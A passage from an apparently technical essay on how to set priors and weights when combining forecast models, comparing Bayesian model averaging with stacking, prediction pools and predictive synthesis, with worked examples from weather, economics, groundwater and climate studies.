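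Returning to equal weights also isn't very cautious when none of the eight models has shown skill, because it still averages their forecasts. Chen and van den Dool acknowledge that operational forecasters would return to climatology in that case, and they leave for future work a system that combines both defaults.

### Choosing the strength of the pull

A short record can't reliably determine how cautious the prior should be. In the opening example, the prior probability of six, three and one wins in ten winters was 0.015 with Dirichlet parameters of 1, 0.017 with parameters of 10, and 0.014 if the models were exactly equal. These probabilities are so close that the record hardly helps to choose between a weak pull, a strong one and no differences in skill. After a hundred winters with the same proportions, the record would be about ten times as probable with parameters of 1 as with parameters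 of 10. By then the choice would matter much less, because the two priors would give similar weights.

Forecasters can instead increase the pull until the weights stop changing erratically. Peña and van den Dool raised $\lambda$ in steps of 0.05, usually to no more than 0.5, until the weights were stable and none was clearly negative. They later tested a version that pulled toward skill-based weights. Its forecasts were most accurate with $\lambda$ between about 0.6 and 2.0, a stronger pull than stable weights had required. Accuracy varied little within that range, so a rough guess at $\lambda$ may be good enough.

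Choosing the strength that forecasts best on left-out years can fit noise, although it seems more direct. A fair test needs a second layer of cross-validation, with other years that play no part in choosing the strength. Peña and van den Dool report that when DelSole chose a separate strength for each grid point and tested it this way, the forecasts did not improve. Using one strength for a whole region makes the choice less likely to fit noise.

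Epidemics make the problem harder because weights from past seasons may not suit the current one. Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich developed an ensemble for US influenza forecasts that needs no past data at the start of a season and updates its weights every week. A penalty keeps the early weights from reacting too strongly to a few results. They tried different penalty strengths and found that the ensemble beat an equally weighted one and performed about as well as one with fixed weights based on past seasons.

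If the pull toward equality is too strong, bad models keep their influence, as the constant hog-price forecast did in Bessler and Chamberlain's test. A forecaster can cause this accidentally by adding models. Parameters of 10 each amount to thirty imaginary outcomes for three models but five hundred for fifty, so a setting that was moderate for a small ensemble can keep the weights in a large one almost equal whatever the data. Keeping the sum of the parameters fixed avoids this.

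Too strong a pull toward climatology makes forecasts underconfident. With a 30-year record and a weight of 1 in Rajagopalan's formula, the probability of a wet season rises only to 50% even if all ten of a model's runs predict one. Climatology can also become outdated. Robertson and colleagues defined their categories using the period from 1968 to 1997, but the climate has warmed, and in many places seasons that counted as warm then now occur more than a third of the time. A forecaster who relies on the old frequencies would underestimate the chance of a warm season.

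## Stacking and other methods that do not assume a true model

Forecasters who combine models of the weather or the economy don't believe that any of them is literally true. This is a serious objection to any prior over models, whether equal or skill-based. If every model is wrong, the probability that model A is true is zero, so a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B doesn't describe anyone's beliefs. A good verification record doesn't answer the objection, because it is evidence only that a model forecasts well.

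Steel addressed this by treating the prior as a belief about which model is the most useful proxy. That gives the prior a meaning, but BMA then searches for the single best proxy, while the forecaster wants the best combined forecast. These aims can require very different weights.

### Why BMA settles on one model

Suppose that on some days model A gives the outcome a density of 0.4 and model B gives it 0.1, and on all other days the densities are reversed. If A does better on 51.8% of days, its log score exceeds B's by an average of about 0.05 per day. Bayes' rule adds up these daily differences, so from equal priors the odds on A after $n$ days are about $e^{0.05n}$.

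| Days | Odds on A | BMA weight of A | Weight of A in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.99995 | 0.53 |

A is no better on day 200 than on day 20. The forecaster has only become more certain that A is slightly better than B. Yet the best mixture has an average log score of −1.39, compared with −1.58 for A alone, an improvement four times as large as A's lead over B. On A's bad days, the outcome has a density of 0.24 under the mixture, compared with 0.1 under A.

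BMA can also give most of the weight to the wrong model. The table assumes that A does better on exactly 51.8% of the days, but in about 28% of 200-day records B would be ahead by luck. BMA would then usually give B more than 250 times as much weight as A.

A prior over models can do little about this. If BMA updates its weights after every outcome, its total log score is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_{\text{BMA}}(y_t)=\log\sum_i P(M_i)\,p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid M_i)$$

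The right-hand side cannot exceed the log-likelihood of the best single model, and with equal priors over $K$ models it falls short by at most $\log K$. Even a perfect prior can therefore gain at most $\log K$ over an equal one, or 0.69 over the whole record for two models. In the example, the mixture gains 40 over A in 200 days. The limit is less restrictive for short records, since 0.69 spread over ten outcomes is more than A's average lead over B.

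*Bayesian Ensembling* compares combining models to investing. Each model is a stock, and the density it gives to an outcome is that day's return. A fixed mixture corresponds to an investor who rebalances to the same proportions every day. BMA corresponds to one who divides the money once, according to the prior, and never trades again, so nearly all the money eventually ends up in one stock.

### Stacking of predictive distributions

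Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast score best. Statisticians first used it for single-number forecasts. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it to whole distributions. Their weights maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and $y_{-i}$ is the data without observation $i$. Each density therefore comes from a model that has not seen the outcome. Refitting every model for every omitted observation would be slow, so Yao and colleagues approximate these densities from a single fit.

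BMA sums each model's log densities separately. Stacking averages the models' densities before taking the logarithm, so a low density from one model reduces the score only a little if another model gave that outcome a high density. Stacking's objective has the same form as the likelihood used to fit Raftery and colleagues' mixture weights.

In one simulation, Yao and colleagues drew data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 1. The eight candidate models were normal distributions with the same variance and integer means from 1 to 8. BMA converged on the model with a mean of 3, while stacking combined several models and had a better average log score except in extremely small samples.

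However, stacking could not recover the true distribution. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the models with means of 3 and 4 give the right mean, but a variance of 1.24 instead of 1. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, also notes that weighted sums of distributions cannot reproduce every true distribution.

The same simulation showed that duplicate models can distort BMA's weights. With 15 observations, the typical odds on the model with a mean of 3 over the one with a mean of 4 are 4.5 to 1. If the forecaster includes five copies of the weaker model and gives every model an equal prior, the copies together outweigh the better model. BMA's forecasts got worse as Yao and colleagues added copies, while stacking's hardly changed. A skill-based prior has the same problem if it scores each copy separately.

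Yao and colleagues compared stacking with BMA on 15 nested regressions, the largest of which was the true model. BMA should do best when the true model is among the candidates, but in large samples only stacking put nearly all its weight on that model. BMA did not because its marginal likelihoods depended on vague priors for the regression coefficients.

A recent test on real data found no gain in accuracy from stacking over BMA. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, had a language model write up to 250 statistical models for each of three hazards from a description of the problem. They fitted the models to expected annual losses in 20 US counties and tested them on ten others. BMA gave one model at least 0.998 of the weight for every hazard, while stacking's largest weight ranged from 0.59 to 0.76. BMA and stacking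 had log scores of −5.98 and −6.00 for hurricanes, −177.92 and −177.90 for wildfires, and −370.34 each for inland floods. Ten counties are too few to reveal a modest difference, but the test shows that more even weights don't necessarily improve a forecast.

### Optimal prediction pools

Economists developed nearly the same method for time series. In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, Geweke and Amisano (2009) choose the weights that would have given the combination the highest total log score over its past forecasts. Each forecast uses only earlier data, so the method doesn't need to leave observations out.

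In *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, Geweke and Amisano show how a clearly inferior model can still be useful. Their better model gives almost no probability to a range of values that occurs about 5% of the time. The other model covers that range but puts much of its probability on values that are unlikely to occur. Over 100 outcomes, their expected log scores are −269.1 and −307.5, so BMA gives the second model a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The best pool gives it a weight of 0.092 and has an expected score of −230.3, close to the −225.3 of the true distribution. Reducing the better model's weight to 0.908 lowers the log score by at most 0.10 per outcome, and the pool gains far more whenever a value falls in the range that the better model nearly rules out.

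Geweke and Amisano then combined three models that each forecast seven quarterly US economic series jointly from 1966 to 2010. One model is based on economic theory about households and firms, and the others are a vector autoregression and a factor model. The table gives average log scores per quarter. The BMA figures follow from the models' scores, assuming equal priors in 1966.

| Forecast | 1966–2010 | 1985–2007 |
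|---|---|---|
| Theory-based model | −6.19 | −4.76 |
| Vector autoregression | −6.29 | −4.48 |
| Factor model | −6.11 | −4.81 |
| BMA | −6.11 | −4.81 |
| Pool with equal weights | −5.80 | −4.49 |
| Pool with the best weights in hindsight | −5.80 | −4.39 |

From the early 1970s, BMA gave almost all its weight to the factor model, which had the best record overall but was the worst of the three models between 1985 and 2007. Over the full period, pooling the three models, with either equal weights or weights chosen in hindsight, gave the outcomes a density about 36% higher per quarter than the factor model did. A perfect prior over models would have raised BMA's log density by only 0.006 per quarter, compared with about 0.3 from pooling. The gain from pooling came from keeping all three models, since the hindsight weights did almost no better than equal weights. Between 1985 and 2007, however,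 the equal-weight pool was slightly worse than the vector autoregression alone.

The earlier paper tested six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index over 7,324 trading days from 1976 to 2005. The table compares each model's own log score with its role in the best pool. GARCH models let volatility depend on recent price movements.

| Model | Log score relative to the best model | Weight in the best pool | Loss to the pool if removed |
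|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH with heavy-tailed shocks | 0 | Largest | 15.5 |
| Markov mixture | −19 | Third largest | 31.3 |
| Stochastic volatility | −143 | Zero | 0 |
| Exponential GARCH | −232 | Second largest | 19.5 |
| Standard GARCH | −257 | Zero | 0 |
| Independent normal returns | −1,253 | Zero | 0 |

A pool that recalculated its weights daily from past forecasts scored −9,267.8, about 49 points better than the best single model. The gain is less than 0.01 per day, but BMA could not have achieved it with any prior over these models.

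The table also shows that a skill-based prior can go badly wrong when it is based on each model's separate performance. Exponential GARCH scored 89 points below the stochastic volatility model, so a prior based on the full log score would have nearly eliminated it. Yet it received the second-largest weight in the pool, and the stochastic volatility model received none. Of the three models in the pool, the one with the best individual score was also the one whose removal would hurt the pool least.

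### Bayesian predictive synthesis

Stacking and prediction pools mix the forecasts as the models issue them. If every model is too cold, as at Packwood, no mixture of their means can be warm enough. McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, deal with this by treating the forecasts as data. The forecaster builds a model of how they relate to the outcome, and the consensus is

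$$p(y\mid h_1,\dots,h_J)=\int \alpha(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_J)\prod_{j=1}^{J}h_j(x_j)\,dx_1\cdots dx_J$$

Here $h_j$ is the density that model $j$ forecasts, and $x_j$ is a value drawn from it. The synthesis function $\alpha$ is the forecaster's distribution for the outcome if the models had predicted exactly those values. In practice, one draws a value from each forecast, then draws the outcome from $\alpha$ given those values, and repeats this many times. If $\alpha$ puts a fixed probability on each $x_j$, the result is a mixture of the forecasts, so BMA is a special case.

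For time series, McAlinn and West use a regression whose coefficients can drift:

$$y_t=\theta_{0t}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{jt}x_{jt}+\nu_t$$

The intercept $\theta_{0t}$ corrects biases that the models share. The other coefficients adjust for overlap between the models, because the regression estimates them together. They can be negative and don't have to sum to one. The variance of the error $\nu_t$ also changes over time.

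Suppose two models forecast inflation of 2% and 3%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and both have been forecasting too high. A consensus with an intercept of −0.4, a coefficient of 0.5 on each forecast and an error variance of 0.1 has a mean of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 0.47 points. An equal mixture of the two forecasts has a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 0.71 points.

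McAlinn and West tested the method on quarterly forecasts of US inflation from 1990 to 2014, using four simple models. They fitted a separate synthesis for each lead time. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Forecast | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0598 | 0.4156 |
| BMA | 0.0617 | 0.4882 |
| Equal mixture | 0.0575 | 0.4275 |
| Predictive synthesis | 0.0512 | 0.3686 |

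Synthesis had 17% lower error than BMA one quarter ahead and 24% lower error four quarters ahead. Its error was also 11% and 14% lower than the equal mixture's at those horizons. By 1990, BMA had put nearly all its weight on one model. Synthesis could reduce that model's influence when the model's forecasts deteriorated during the 2008 financial crisis.

The comparison covers only one economic series. It also leaves out BMA with forgetting, so some of the advantage may come from letting the weights change over time rather than from abandoning model probabilities. McAlinn and West chose their priors and rates of adaptation partly because those settings gave good forecasts, although they report similar conclusions with nearby values.

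### How the prior returns

Stacking avoids a prior over models, but it still has to estimate weights from a finite record. In the example with models A and B, the best weight for A is 0.53. The estimate of that weight has a standard deviation of 0.19 after 20 days and 0.06 after 200. Yao and colleagues found stacking unstable in very small samples, and they suggest stronger priors on the weights when there are many models.

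Requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one already provides some protection. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that, for minimum-variance weights, this requirement has the same effect as shrinking the estimated covariances of the forecasts. Predictive synthesis drops the requirement, so it depends more on its prior.

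Like the EM algorithm, stacking implicitly uses a flat prior over weight vectors. A forecaster can include past skill by choosing the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\log w_k$$

where the targets $s_k$ come from an earlier record and sum to one. The added term is a Dirichlet prior with parameters $1+\lambda s_k$, and $\lambda$ acts as a number of imaginary outcomes.

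If A does better on 14 of 20 days, stacking alone gives it a weight of 0.83. With $\lambda$ at 20, its weight falls to 0.59 if the target is 0.5, and to 0.44 if the target is set at 0.3 from an earlier record. If A does better on 104 of 200 days, the target of 0.3 reduces its weight only from 0.53 to 0.48. This prior has a clear meaning even if every model is false, because it describes which combinations are likely to forecast well.

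Two recent methods each contain part of this approach. Bhide and colleagues add the same kind of term to stacking but use the BMA weights as targets. Those weights come from the same 20 counties as the stacking objective, so their method counts the same evidence twice. The pull toward those targets must have been very weak for hurricanes, since the model that BMA favoured received almost no weight. Su and colleagues take their targets from the historical record but do not revise them using new outcomes. A skill-based prior for stacking would combine the historical targets with the new outcomes.

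The S&P results suggest that the targets should come from weights that worked well in an earlier combination rather than from the models' separate scores. For example, a hydrologist could use stacking weights from a river with a long record as targets for a neighbouring river.

Methods that update the weights after every outcome need starting weights, which can also be based on past skill. Soft-Bayes, one such method in *Bayesian Ensembling*, has the same formula as Veenhuis's decaying average, but with an adjustable learning rate in place of 0.05. At a rate of 1, it becomes Bayes' rule. If each outcome has the same density under all the models, the weights never change, so the starting weights matter most when the new data cannot distinguish between the models.

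*Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) describes a version of stacking in which each model's weight varies with the characteristics of the case. This requires many more coefficients, so a prior pulls each model's coefficients toward a common mean estimated from the data. Seasonal forecasters could use the same structure to give a model more weight in El Niño years, with a prior based on its past skill in those years.

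Predictive synthesis requires the analyst to choose a prior for the coefficients (*Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk*, 2026). McAlinn and West centred theirs on equal weights and an intercept of zero. For forecasts one quarter ahead, they gave each coefficient a prior standard deviation of about 1, so the data could quickly change the weights. For four quarters ahead, where they expected the models to provide little information, they reduced it to about 0.01. The method's largest improvement over BMA came at this longer horizon, with a prior that strongly favoured even weights.

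## How far the prior moves the consensus

Forecasters who choose different priors can still arrive at the same forecast. The prior's effect on the consensus depends on each model's weight after updating on the data and on how far apart the models' forecasts are. A forecaster can calculate this effect before deciding how much effort to spend on the prior.

Suppose three models forecast that a river will rise by 1 m, 2 m and 4 m, and recent data support them in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. Three forecasters apply Bayes' rule with different priors. The first gives the models equal priors. The second, whose verification record agrees with the recent data, uses priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The third, whose record shows the last model doing best, uses 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

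| Priors | Final weights | Consensus (m) | Consensus with four times the evidence (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 1.71 | 1.07 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.77, 0.19, 0.03 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 2.11 | 1.11 |

The simple average, which ignores both the priors and the data, is 2.33 m. All three Bayesian answers are lower, because even the third forecaster's priors only partly offset the data. Four times as much evidence of the same kind raises each ratio to the fourth power, so the support becomes 1 to 0.06 to 0.004. The gap between the second and third forecasters' answers is 1.2 m with no data, about 0.8 m with the original data, and 0.08 m with four times as much.

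### A rule for small changes

Let $q_i$ be the prior of model $i$ before rescaling, $L_i$ its likelihood and $f_i$ its forecast. Bayes' rule makes each final weight $w_i$ proportional to $q_iL_i$, so the consensus is

$$m=\frac{\sum_j q_jL_jf_j}{\sum_j q_jL_j}$$

If the forecaster raises $q_i$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, the consensus becomes

$$\frac{m+\varepsilon w_if_i}{1+\varepsilon w_i}\approx m+\varepsilon\,w_i(f_i-m)$$

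A small fractional change in $q_i$ is the same as a small change in its logarithm, so

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial\log q_i}=w_i\,(f_i-m)$$

The influence of a model's prior is therefore the model's weight times its forecast minus the consensus, that is, weight × (forecast − consensus). With equal priors, the influences in the river example are −0.41, 0.08 and 0.33 m. The third model has half the weight of the second but four times the influence, because its forecast is 2.29 m from the consensus and the second model's is 0.29 m away. A 10% increase in the third model's prior raises the consensus by about 0.03 m. The influences always sum to zero, since raising every prior by the same percentage doesn't change the consensus after rescaling.

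For a large change, the forecaster can use an exact version. Multiplying model $i$'s prior by $r$ moves the consensus by

$$\frac{(r-1)\,w_i}{1+(r-1)\,w_i}\,(f_i-m)$$

Doubling the third model's prior moves the consensus from 1.71 m to 2.00 m. The rule for small changes would have predicted 1.94 m.

With two models, the influence of the first model's prior simplifies to $w(1-w)(f_1-f_2)$, where $w$ is the first model's weight. This is a quarter of the difference between the forecasts when the weights are equal, 9% of it when one model has a weight of 0.9, and 1% at 0.99. The prior has the most influence when the forecasts differ and the data do not clearly favor either model. If the forecasts are the same, the prior does not affect the consensus.

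More evidence can also change which priors matter most. With four times the evidence, the influences in the river example shrink to −0.07, 0.05 and 0.01 m. The second model's prior now matters more than the third's, because the third model has almost no weight left.

### The effect on the spread

The prior also changes how uncertain the combined forecast is. As with the temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, the variance has two parts, but here each model $i$ can have its own variance $s_i^2$:

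$$V=\sum_i w_is_i^2+\sum_i w_i(f_i-m)^2$$

The first sum is the within-model variance, and the second is the between-model variance, which measures how much the models disagree. In the river example, suppose each model's forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m, so the within-model variance is always 1 m².

| Priors | Between-model variance | Share of total | Standard deviation (m) | Chance of a rise above 4 m |
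|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.06 | 51% | 1.44 | 8% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.40 | 29% | 1.18 | 2% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.46 | 59% | 1.57 | 14% |
| None (simple average) | 1.56 | 61% | 1.60 | 17% |

The third forecaster's consensus is 1.6 times the second's, but the third forecaster's probability of a rise above 4 m is more than six times as high. That probability depends almost entirely on the third model's weight, because such a rise is very unlikely under the other two models. For a town with a 4 m flood wall, the choice of prior therefore matters much more than the change in the consensus alone would indicate. The rule for small changes also applies to this probability, with each $f_i$ replaced by the probability of the event under model $i$, and $m$ by the combined probability.

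A similar calculation gives the influence of a prior on the total variance:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\log q_i}=w_i\left[s_i^2+(f_i-m)^2-V\right]$$

Giving a model a higher prior therefore widens the combined forecast if the model's own variance plus its squared distance from the consensus exceeds the total variance. With equal priors, that sum is 6.2 for the third model and the total variance is 2.1, so a higher prior for the third model raises and widens the combined forecast. A higher prior for either of the other models narrows it.

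If the river does rise by 4 m, the second forecaster, who had the narrowest distribution, will also have been the furthest off.

### Priors from expert judgement

The most direct studies of how the prior affects BMA come from groundwater research, where several descriptions of the rock often fit the few measurements from wells and boreholes equally well. The priors in these studies came from expert judgement or hypothetical states of knowledge, not from verification, so the studies show how far a prior can move a forecast but not whether a prior based on past skill would move it in the right direction.

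Two of the studies used data from the same rock formation. Ye, Neuman and Meyer (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Bayesian Averaging of Spatial Variability Models in Unsaturated Fractured Tuff*, combined models of how easily air flows through fractured volcanic rock. Each model uses a different variogram, a curve that describes how much measurements differ as the distance between them grows. The team left out one borehole at a time and predicted its measurements from the others. The weighted average of four models did better than any individual model, but how to set the priors remained an open question.

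A follow-up the next year took up that question. Ye, Neuman and colleagues, in *Sensitivity analysis and assessment of prior model probabilities in MLBMA*, compared equal priors for seven such models with priors from a maximum-entropy method. The entropy of a set of priors is

$$H=-\sum_i P(M_i)\log P(M_i)$$

which is largest when the priors are equal. An analyst states only how plausible some models are relative to others, and the method returns the most even priors that satisfy those statements. In the river example, an analyst might say only that the first model is at least as plausible as the other two together. The method would then return 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which give a consensus of 1.45 m. The analyst doesn't have to invent exact numbers for opinions that are vague.

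Different analysts will make different statements and get different priors. Ye and colleagues prefer to choose among these priors after seeing the data, by taking the one that the data make most likely. This uses the same measurements to select the prior and to compute the likelihood, so it risks a form of double counting. They also describe a way to choose before seeing the data, by taking the prior with the lowest entropy. This avoids reusing the data but favors the analyst with the strongest opinions, who may not be the best informed. They note that the lowest-entropy prior doesn't guarantee the best predictions, although it did produce them in this case.

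The maximum-entropy priors led to better predictions than either equal priors or a set of informed priors that violated parsimony, the principle of preferring the simpler of two models that fit equally well. They also left the least entropy in the final weights, but this is weaker evidence for them, because any prior that gives more weight to the model the data already favour will reduce that entropy. In the river example, priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 reduce it from 0.96 to 0.63, whether or not the first model is the best one.

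### Scanning every possible prior

In *Sensitivity analysis of prior model probabilities and the value of prior knowledge*, Rojas, Feyen and Dassargues (2009) divided the whole space of possible priors for seven groundwater models and repeated the BMA calculation for a large number of combinations. Steps of 0.1, for example, would give 8,008 combinations. The aquifer was hypothetical, so the true conditions were known.

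The final model weights, the mean and variance of the predictions, and the estimated uncertainty about the choice of model were all very sensitive to the prior. An earlier study by the same team, *Conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater modeling* by Rojas, Feyen and Dassargues, helps to explain why. It tested the underlying method on a hypothetical aquifer with two water-bearing layers separated by a less permeable one. The models' predictions of the water budget varied considerably, but 16 measurements of water level were not enough to distinguish between the models, and in that situation the final weights stay close to the priors.

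The 2009 study also tested priors built with a maximum-entropy method from three hypothetical states of knowledge about the models. Good prior knowledge reduced the variance of the predictions by up to 60% compared with an uninformative prior, but the between-model share of that variance did not fall substantially.

A prior that favours some models over others should reduce the effect of their disagreement, so the between-model share of the variance can stay the same only if the within-model variance falls in proportion. Suppose the total variance is 10, of which 3 is between models and 7 within them. If the total falls by 60% and the share is unchanged, the new total is 4, with 1.2 between models and 2.8 within them. A prior over models doesn't change the variance of any one model's forecast, so the within-model variance can fall only if weight moves to models with narrower forecasts. This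 can't happen in the river example, where all the forecasts are equally uncertain, and the between-model share falls from 51% to 29% when the forecaster adopts the second set of priors.

Rojas and colleagues treat the lower variance as better predictive performance. That is reasonable if the prior knowledge is correct, but mistaken confidence would also reduce the variance. They conclude that prior knowledge alone cannot reduce the share further and recommend combining it with more data.

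The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *On the value of conditioning data to reduce conceptual model uncertainty* (Rojas, Feyen and colleagues, 2010) tested several kinds on a modified version of the aquifer. Water-level measurements ruled out the two simplest of seven models but did little to separate the rest. Measurements of how easily water flows through the rock narrowed the set further and made the predictions more accurate. Observations of groundwater flow and river discharge separated the models better still and drastically reduced the variance.

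For some predictions, however, one model that differed strongly from the others offset part of the improvement. Rojas and colleagues suggest finding the model whose predictions deviate most and collecting data that could rule it out. The rule for small changes leads to nearly the same advice, but it also accounts for the model's weight. Drilling a new borehole to test a model with an extreme forecast is not worthwhile if the model's weight is 0.001.

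### Thousands of observations that barely separate the models

The prior can still matter when the dataset is large. Ye, Pohlmann and colleagues compared five models of recharge, the water that reaches an aquifer from the surface, for the Death Valley region of Nevada and California in *On Evaluation of Recharge Model Uncertainty*. Seven experts each assigned prior probabilities to the models, ranging from 5% to 45%, and the team averaged them. For each recharge model, the team then fitted a regional groundwater model to 4,963 observations.

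| Recharge model | Average expert prior | Final weight, expert priors | Final weight, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watershed model with surface run-on | 30% | 83.25% | 76.82% |
| Chloride balance, two exclusion zones | 20% | 16.75% | 23.18% |
| Maxey–Eakin (a simple rainfall rule) | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Chloride balance, one exclusion zone | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Watershed model without run-on | 11% | 0% | 0% |

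The experts considered the simple rainfall rule the second most plausible model, but the observations eliminated it under either prior. After that, only the prior ratio between the two surviving models affected the consensus. Equal priors gave final odds of 3.3 to 1 in favour of the watershed model. The experts' prior ratio of 30 to 20 multiplied those odds by 1.5, giving 5 to 1. If the two models disagreed by 10 m about the water level in a well, switching from equal priors to the experts' priors would move the consensus by 64 cm.

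Ye and colleagues point out that the prior still mattered despite the large number of observations. This was because the two surviving models fitted the observations almost equally well. The models' total squared errors, weighted by the precision of the observations, were 33,602 and 33,564, a difference of about 0.1%. Thousands more observations of the same kind might separate the models, but so could a few dozen in places where their predictions differ.

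The choice of information criterion had a much larger effect than the prior. Exact marginal likelihoods are hard to compute for models this complex, so the team approximated them as $\exp(-\mathrm{IC}/2)$, where IC is an information criterion that combines the model's misfit with a penalty for complexity. The Kashyap criterion, which the team considers more reliable because it allows for the quality of the data, gave the odds of 3.3 to 1 for the watershed model. The two common alternatives, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, reverse the ranking. With equal priors, their published values imply odds of about 90 to 1 and 100,000 to 1, respectively, for the chloride model. A forecaster who tests only the prior in such a case will greatly underestimate how much the result depends on judgement.

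The same group later combined the five recharge models with five interpretations of the geology, which gave 25 groundwater models for an area where the United States had tested nuclear weapons underground. In *A Model-Averaging Method for Assessing Groundwater Conceptual Model Uncertainty*, Ye, Pohlmann and colleagues found that every information criterion gave nearly all the weight to two of the 25 models, though not always the same two. The models predicted very different flows, and the team thought that keeping only two would understate the uncertainty, so it switched to a likelihood measure that is inversely proportional to a power of the squared error, the same form as the inverse-error prior. The final weights ranged from 1% to 14%.

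That decision gave the prior more influence. The experts gave one model a prior of 8.4%, about twice the average of 4%, which raised its final weight from 6% under equal priors to 13%. If no other model's prior had changed, the consensus would have moved about 7% of the way toward that model's forecast. Between-model variance was much larger than within-model variance, so such a shift could be substantial for a model with an unusual forecast. Ye and colleagues did not measure how their priors affected the predicted flows, or use cross-validation to check whether the more even weights predicted better than the concentrated ones.

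### Priors on which models to include

Some forecasters use BMA to decide which models belong in a regression. Samadi, Pourreza-Bilondi and colleagues did this in *Bayesian Model Averaging With Fixed and Flexible Priors*, combining four rainfall-runoff models to predict the daily flow of a river in the southeastern United States from 2003 to 2005. Four models can form 16 combinations, including the one with no models. The forecaster needs a prior over these combinations and another over the regression coefficients.

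Equal probabilities for the 16 combinations make a middling number of models most likely. Six of the 16 contain exactly two models and only one contains all four, so the prior probability of needing every model is 6%. With ten models, it would be 0.1%. A forecaster who believes each model adds something useful shouldn't treat this prior as uninformative.

Samadi and colleagues tested several priors of both kinds. The equal prior over combinations and an informative prior on which models to include both had significantly lower predictive errors, while one of the priors on the coefficients produced more uncertain forecasts. Because the equal prior also did well, the results don't show that adding prior information reduced the errors.

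### Two neutral-looking priors for 38 climate models

Priors over weight vectors have the same difficulty: two priors can give every model the same mean weight and still produce very different forecasts. Grusdt and colleagues showed this with 38 climate models. They judged weighted averages of the models by comparing their equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles, with a published distribution of plausible values based on several lines of research.

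The analysis used two Dirichlet priors, both of which gave every model a mean weight of 1/38. With all the parameters at 1, the weighted average stayed close to the simple average of the models, even after accounting for the evidence. With all the parameters at 1/38, the evidence pulled the weighted average down to about 3 °C, within the likely range.

The difference arises because, for a given mean, the variance of a weight under a Dirichlet prior is proportional to $1/(\alpha_0+1)$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters. Setting all 38 parameters to 1 makes $\alpha_0 = 38$ and gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.026. Setting them to 1/38 makes $\alpha_0 = 1$ and raises the standard deviation to 0.113. The chance that a particular model has a weight above 0.2 is about 1 in 4,000 under the first prior and about 1 in 24 under the second.

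For the forecast, the spread of the weighted average matters more than the spread of any single weight. The weights must sum to one, so when one rises the others tend to fall. Allowing for this, the variance of the weighted average before any data is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_if_i\Big)=\frac{S^2}{\alpha_0+1}$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the models' values around their simple average.

| Each parameter | Sum | Standard deviation of a weight | Standard deviation of the weighted average |
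|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 0.026 | 0.16 $S$ |
| 1/38 | 1 | 0.113 | 0.71 $S$ |

Suppose the models' sensitivities have a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the evidence points to a value 0.7 °C below their average, with an uncertainty of 0.6 °C. If every distribution is treated as normal, the evidence moves the weighted average by roughly 0.05 °C under the first prior and 0.41 °C under the second. The first shift is small because parameters of 1 make every set of weights equally likely, and with 38 models nearly all of those sets produce an average close to the unweighted mean.

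The two priors differ more in larger ensembles. With $N$ models, the standard deviation of the weighted average is $\sqrt{(N+1)/2}$ times as large under the second prior as under the first, which is 1.4 times for three models and 4.4 times for 38. A forecaster who finds little difference between the priors in a small ensemble therefore cannot assume the same of a large one.

The prior also affects the stated uncertainty about future warming. Grusdt and colleagues applied the weights to projections for this century under a scenario of very high emissions. The prior with parameters of 1/38 narrowed the range of the projections before they used any evidence. The 90% range of the unweighted models was on average 1.36 times as wide as the range under this prior, close to the factor of $\sqrt2=1.41$ that the variance formula gives for the standard deviation. With parameters of 1, the formula gives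 a factor of 6.2. The range was extremely narrow in that case and almost the same with and without the evidence, so a reader who saw only the final projection could easily mistake the effect of averaging for knowledge about the climate.

The team recommends parameters of 1/$N$ as a general choice because they let the weighted averages cover much of the models' range. But that prior also contains a strong assumption that a good combination relies on very few models. The effective number of models in a combination is one over the sum of the squared weights, which equals $N$ when the weights are equal and 1 when a single model has all the weight. Calculated from the average sum of squares under each prior, the effective number is about 20 when the parameters are 1 and about 2 when they are 1/38. An analyst who expects most of the 38 models to contribute may want parameters between those two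 values.

The weights are hard to judge from past temperatures. Between 1950 and 2014, the average error per time step was 0.580 for the weighted average and 0.582 for the unweighted one. Grusdt and colleagues expected a small difference, because climate sensitivity has had little influence on warming so far and will matter much more later in the century.

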